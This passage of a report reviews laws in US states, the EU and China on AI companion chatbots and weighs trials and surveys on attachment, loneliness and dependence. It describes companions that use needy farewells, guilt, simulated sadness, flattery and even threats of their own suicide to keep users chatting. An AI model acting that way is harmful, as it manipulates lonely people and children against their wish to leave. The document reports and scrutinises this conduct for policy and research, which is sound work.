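The suicide procedures address a graver danger, but they are mostly triggered by what the user says. A procedure that responds only to the user's distress might miss a companion that threatens its own suicide. California's version also requires companies to have a way of preventing their chatbots from producing suicide content, which ought to cover such a threat.

### Stricter rules for children

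Ten of the 12 states add protections for minors. These generally include reasonable measures to prevent manipulative engagement, such as awarding points for continuing to chat, and practices that foster emotional dependence, such as discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Such rules address a design's purpose and its effect on the user. Connecticut's rule is broader and, from 2027, will forbid a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions, even if the model came up with the behaviour by itself.

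California went further in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on children's chatbot sessions. One of the bills, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

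New York followed on 28 October 2026 with a law, S9051B. According to the consultant Markus Brinsa in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), the law restricts 12 kinds of feature for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of something a child confided earlier. It treats users as minors until they show that they are adults. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to keep those users talking.

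This is the most direct attempt in these laws to regulate displays of emotion. It would restrict "Please don't leave, I need you!", which added 26 seconds in the Jessie experiment. It is less clear whether a limit on simulated emotion would restrict "one more thing", which added 82 seconds. Such a limit can also restrict harmless uses, such as a tutoring program that sounds pleased when a child solves a problem. A rule about goodbyes would be narrower and cover both messages.

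Rules for children also depend on knowing which users are children. Kuyda told Rödder that users do not want to show identity documents, and that a companion app would have to store those documents alongside extremely sensitive conversations. This is a serious objection to checking age with identity documents, but a weaker one to Adam's Law, because a company that prefers not to check ages can give all its users the safer version.

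### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act regulates the purpose and effect of AI systems more than the emotions they display. It bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban covers these techniques only when the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

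The words "or the effect" are useful because nobody outside the companies knows whether the farewells are intentional. The obstacle is the requirement of significant harm, which an extra 82 seconds of chat would not meet. A threat of suicide that kept someone in a relationship they wanted to leave might meet it, but a regulator would have to show what harm that person suffered. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, but it does not list loneliness. This ban could help children and people in poverty, though again only where significant harm is likely.

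Two other parts of the Act have limited relevance to companion apps. One bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. But the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so an app that infers from typed words that a user is lonely falls outside the definition. The other part, due to apply from August 2026, requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Act has no specific rules for machines that display emotions of their own.

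*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation BEUC with a law clinic at Sciences Po, tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It finds that the AI Act, data-protection law and consumer law are promising but offer limited protection in practice against designs that cause dependence.

China's approach comes closest to regulating what a companion app does when a user tries to leave. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI. Under the draft, providers may not make it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or induce addiction. Emotional companion apps must also give users an easy way to exit, and must stop when a user asks to leave by button or keyword. After two hours of continuous use, the app must remind the user to take a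 break.

The rule on leaving applies to adults as well as children, requires no proof of harm and does not depend on whether the reply is emotional. Saying "One more thing" to a user who is leaving would seem to break it as clearly as a message that describes grabbing the user's arm. The rule on design goals would be harder to apply, because a company can say it only wanted its users to be happy, and its training targets may be the only evidence against that claim.

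### What regulators and courts have done

Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika several million euros in 2025. Kuyda told Rödder that the case was mainly about simple things such as an age gate, which the app has had since 2023, and that the company had resolved it. Families have also sued over the deaths of Sewell Setzer, who had fallen in love with a character on Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT. They accuse the companies of inadequate safety measures. These cases concern age checks, personal data and suicide, not how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye.

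An American case about dating apps may be a closer precedent. Match Group had sent people notifications that someone liked them, to draw them back or sell them subscriptions. Chen and Hiniker describe the resulting permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission, which restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. The commission did not need a law on artificial emotions, because using a false sign of affection to sell a subscription is already a deceptive practice. A company whose companion app starts arguments until the free messages run out might face the same charge, if someone could show that the company planned the arguments or knowingly profited from them.

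Delayed goodbyes are harder to punish individually because each takes up only a minute or so of a user's time, but they are easy to count. De Freitas and colleagues needed 200 short conversations per app and two people to read the replies. A consumer authority could repeat the test every few months, publish the results, and check whether apps that had promised to let people leave were doing so.

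## Does emotional chat create dependence? Trials and surveys of users

The needy farewells kept people talking for a minute or so. The more serious worry is that the many users who talk to a chatbot every day for months become lonelier, see less of other people or find it hard to stop. To find out whether the chatbot causes these problems, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for weeks. Two teams have done this, each with about a thousand people or more.

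### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, and OpenAI says they registered their plan in advance. One group used the ordinary text chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. A second heard a neutral, professional voice. A third heard an engaging voice, more responsive and expressive in tone and words. The researchers also assigned the topics: anything people liked, a daily personal question such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

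Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

In a revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions made no significant difference to these outcomes. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that people who used a voice chatbot ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. But those comparisons adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, which the assignment itself had changed. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Adjusting for something that the treatment affects can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made alike. The assignment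 did cause the extra minutes, although listening to a reply also takes longer than reading it.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, with more problematic use and less time spent with others. This held in every group, but participants chose how much time to spend, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier at the end of the month. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which would not account for events during the month.

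Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Serious dependence was rare. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day.

The comparison of the three versions also did not isolate the effect of emotion, because the plain text chatbot, meant as the control, was the most empathetic. An automatic classifier found empathetic responses in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's.

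### Friendliness as a dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. They trained a steering vector to make Llama-3.1-70B seek a relationship with its user. Adding the vector made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim lived experience and confide in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They made five versions by varying the vector's strength, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone had the same schedule, so the friendly versions were no more available than the formal ones.

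Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy debates. The table gives the average differences in points on scales of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly versions compared with formal ones | Emotional topics compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | no significant difference |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference | −4.3 |
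| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

The friendly versions also made people 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. People were assigned to versions at random, so the friendliness caused these differences. This is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can create some attachment, though the effects are modest. Reliance depended more on the topic than on the manner, so a formal chatbot that discusses someone's problems every day may produce more reliance than a friendly one that discusses politics.

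None of this changed people's emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being. The difference between the friendly and formal versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. Loneliness and social connection did not differ significantly either. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects over a month. It therefore supports neither the claim that a friendly chatbot improves people's lives nor the claim that it damages them within weeks.

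People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations, p = .033). They were no worse off than people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed benefit rather than harm. The comparison between trials is weaker evidence because people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

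Over the month, the friendly versions' lead over the formal ones in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this with dependence on drugs or gambling, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less.

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting from it had gone up or down. For 23% of them, liking fell while sadness rose. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a formal one, one more person showed this pattern. The researchers call it "dependency formation", which is too strong. Ordinary ups and downs in two ratings would put some people in that group, and a person can be sorry to finish a month-long study without having lost control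 of anything. The one test of behaviour was also less clear than the ratings. At the end, 44% of people accepted an offer to say goodbye to their AI, but on average those with friendly versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with formal ones.

Moderate friendliness had the largest effects. Full-strength friendliness put people off, and they became less attached to the model. The median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to the strength that produced the most attachment. A developer who looks for the manner users enjoy most will therefore unintentionally end up close to the one that makes them most attached.

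### Companions on Character.AI

The people in both trials were mostly not companion users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; not the EmoLLM team) surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI. Of these users, 237 also shared their chats, a total of 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

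Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Users scored lower on well-being if they gave companionship as their main reason, described the chatbot as a companion, or had chats that read like companionship. Heavy use alone was associated with higher well-being in the questionnaires, but not in the chat logs. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they told it more about themselves. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that using the chatbot this way made up for having few close relationships.

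Telling a friend something personal usually goes with feeling better. Among Character.AI users, the link between disclosure and well-being depended on why they used the service. In one of the statistical models, each additional standard deviation of disclosure was associated with 0.30 lower well-being for people who mainly wanted company and 0.08 higher well-being for people who mainly wanted something else, such as entertainment. The difference between the groups was not significant when the researchers instead used people's own descriptions to identify who was seeking companionship.

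The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect that a single survey can't establish. As Zhang and colleagues themselves point out, people may look for a companion and confide in it because they are already unhappy. The chats make this plausible. In the most personal ones, 61% of the topics involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts, and mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot is rarely what causes them.

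*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about a year later. How they used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being, but the researchers found an indirect path through time spent with other people. An extra standard deviation of chatbot use went with 0.17 less time with people in person, and each unit of that time went with about 0.14 more well-being. Multiplying these gives a loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in well-being, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

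Even the direction of that path is uncertain, because the second survey measured the later chatbot use, the time with people and the later well-being together. For example, a person who moves to a new city may see fewer friends first and open the app afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not answer the second survey, and they may have been those who did worst or those who had lost interest.

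### Relief from loneliness

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot. Because the survey had no comparison group, it cannot show how lonely the students would have been without Replika, or whether the chatbot helped them.

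Experiments give better evidence of a short-term benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), from De Freitas's group at Harvard, measured how lonely people felt before and after they talked to a chatbot, a chatbot presented as a human, or a human, watched YouTube videos of their choice, or did nothing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews such comparisons, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

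The task assistant is the most useful of these comparisons because, like the companion, it answers at once and for as long as the person wants to talk. If the companion does better, availability alone doesn't explain the difference. But a companion also asks about the person's day, while an assistant waits for a task, so the advantage may come from the attention and not from any emotion in the replies.

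The same review describes a longer study in which people texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more. However, participants had met their peers briefly in person beforehand, which may have given the peers an advantage, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests how these benefits fit with the disappointing results over a month. Friendly versions improved people's mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points more than formal ones, but the gain shrank over the weeks. A chatbot can make a lonely evening easier even if it doesn't improve the month as a whole, and that relief has some value, particularly for people who have nobody to call late at night.

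People also find it easy to tell a machine things. In the same trial, comfort in sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, well above the other signs of attachment, and the friendly manner added only 2.5 points. In the ChatGPT trial, people expressed about as much feeling to the neutral voice as to the engaging one, and they disclosed more by text than to either voice. A virtual interviewer that asks patients how much they drink may therefore get frank answers without a sympathetic voice. What happens after a frank answer matters more, because a clinic can use it to offer treatment while a companion app can only reply.

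Chatbots built for therapy should be judged separately from companion chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people benefited from chatbots designed for psychological support, and Kirk and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to such systems. A therapeutic program can teach exercises and end when the patient improves. If it works, the exercises may be the reason, so its success would not show that a sympathetic manner helped. Nor would the failure of a companion chatbot be evidence against therapeutic ones.

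### Grief after an update

Users who depend on a chatbot also depend on the company that can change it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. In February 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data-protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than GPT-4o.

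| Update | Negative posts in the 30 days before | Negative posts in the 30 days after | Share of posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Some Replika subscribers took the update as a romantic rejection. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, Replika users in another study rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below the people they knew. That difference is consistent with the larger reaction to the Replika update.

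Some of the anger must have been ordinary complaint, since Replika's subscribers had lost a paid feature. The researchers classified words and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post on a forum about a chatbot are more enthusiastic about it than most users. De Freitas accepts that having fewer friends offline may explain part of the reaction. The main weakness of the surveys is that users may already have been unhappy, but that is hard to argue here because the reaction was so sudden.

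The ChatGPT case suggests that making a chatbot safer can hurt some of its users. OpenAI had been trying to reduce ChatGPT's flattery since April 2025, and doing so hurt some of the people who had grown used to it. De Freitas does not regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, because it can make people feel secure and more resilient. The danger is that one company can end it overnight. OpenAI sensibly announced the change in advance, but the share of negative posts still rose by 13 percentage points.

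### What counts as attachment or addiction

Newspapers and researchers often call such users attached or addicted. Dolan reports on a 2026 review which finds that 12 studies of robots and chatbots do not show attachment or addiction in the strict sense. Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University led the review, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*.

In psychology, a person who is attached to someone stays close to them, turns to them when distressed, is distressed by separation, and uses them as a secure base, so fondness or frequent use alone does not count as attachment. A toddler with a secure base explores the playground because a parent is nearby. Few researchers ask whether a chatbot similarly makes its user more willing to go out and meet people. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation and a wish to discuss problems with the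 AI, which covers about half of the definition.

Addiction requires a loss of control, such as repeatedly failing to cut down, or use that crowds out other parts of life and continues despite the harm. Someone who talks to Replika every night for reassurance isn't addicted by this standard if they can skip a night and still go to work. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* notes that the distress after Replika's 2023 update resembled withdrawal, though not in a clinically diagnosable form. Other users responded quite unlike addicts: *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, which describes interviews with 25 Replika users in Norway, reports that updates and glitches damaged trust and led people to abandon the relationship.

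The review is right that researchers have used both words loosely, but its evidence is thin. The original records of the literature search were lost, so the reviewers rechecked the sources, and they do not claim that the resulting set is complete. The review also covers both robots and chatbots, and both old scripted programs and language models, although the reviewers analysed these separately. Twelve studies failed to show addiction, but that is far from proof that nobody is addicted.

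Some users describe something close to dependence. Neuroscience News reports an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including relapse and conflict with the rest of life, and found signs of real disruption. People could not stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, and reported damage to work, studies or relationships. The researchers chose posts by people who were worried, so the analysis cannot show how common the problem is. One of the three main patterns was endless question-and-answer, which does not require the chatbot to display emotion.

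A strict definition of dependence can also miss harm. A man who spends his evenings with a companion chatbot instead of looking for friends may never lose control of his use, and a clinician would find nothing to treat, but after two years he may still have no friends.

### Who is most at risk

The surveys suggest that people with few friends are more at risk if they use a chatbot mainly for company and tell it a great deal. In the ChatGPT trial, dependence was higher among people who had used companion chatbots before, who trusted ChatGPT more or who saw it as a friend. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes questionnaires that link problematic use to fearing rejection and longing for closeness. These correlations are good reasons to look out for such users, but they don't show that the chatbot harmed them.

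The largest gap in this evidence is teenagers. The average age in the ChatGPT trial was nearly 40, and the British trial and the Character.AI survey covered only adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental-health support. The strictest companion laws protect minors, so they rest more on a judgement about risk than on any trial. That is defensible, because a trial that gave lonely 14-year-olds a possibly harmful companion would be hard to justify.

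*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes an effort at Carnegie Mellon University to study harmful chatbot conversations without exposing anyone to them. Hong Shen, Maarten Sap and colleagues read court documents from cases of alleged harm to see how ordinary conversations turned dangerous. They are also developing conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which developers could eventually use to test a system before release. They want to find the right moment to warn a user or change the chatbot's behaviour.

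Court documents cover only cases that went badly, so a warning sign found in them may be just as common among users who come to no harm. Simulated users have the same weakness that limited the tests of EmoLLM. A language model playing a lonely person has no real friends, so it can't show whether a chatbot leads people to neglect theirs. Simulations could still catch obvious failures, such as a chatbot that discourages a user from seeing a doctor.

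### Emotion, or just company?

A chatbot that is available at any hour and asks follow-up questions might attract lonely people even if it never mentioned a feeling. Isolating the effect of emotional expression requires comparison with a non-emotional chatbot that is equally available and attentive. Kirk and colleagues came closest to this, because everyone had the same number of conversations and only the steering differed. But their steering vector combined simulated emotion with jokes, confidences and interest in the user, and any of these could have produced the attachment. The main comparison was also with versions made deliberately cold, so part of the difference may come from coldness putting people off.

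A cleaner trial would give two groups chatbots with the same memory, humour and questions about their day, differing only in emotional language. When a user came back after a weekend, one version would say "I missed you" and the other "We last talked on Friday. How did the weekend go?" If the first group became more attached after several months, the emotional words would be responsible. If both groups became equally attached, removing those words, as some of the new laws for minors would require, would do little to prevent dependence.
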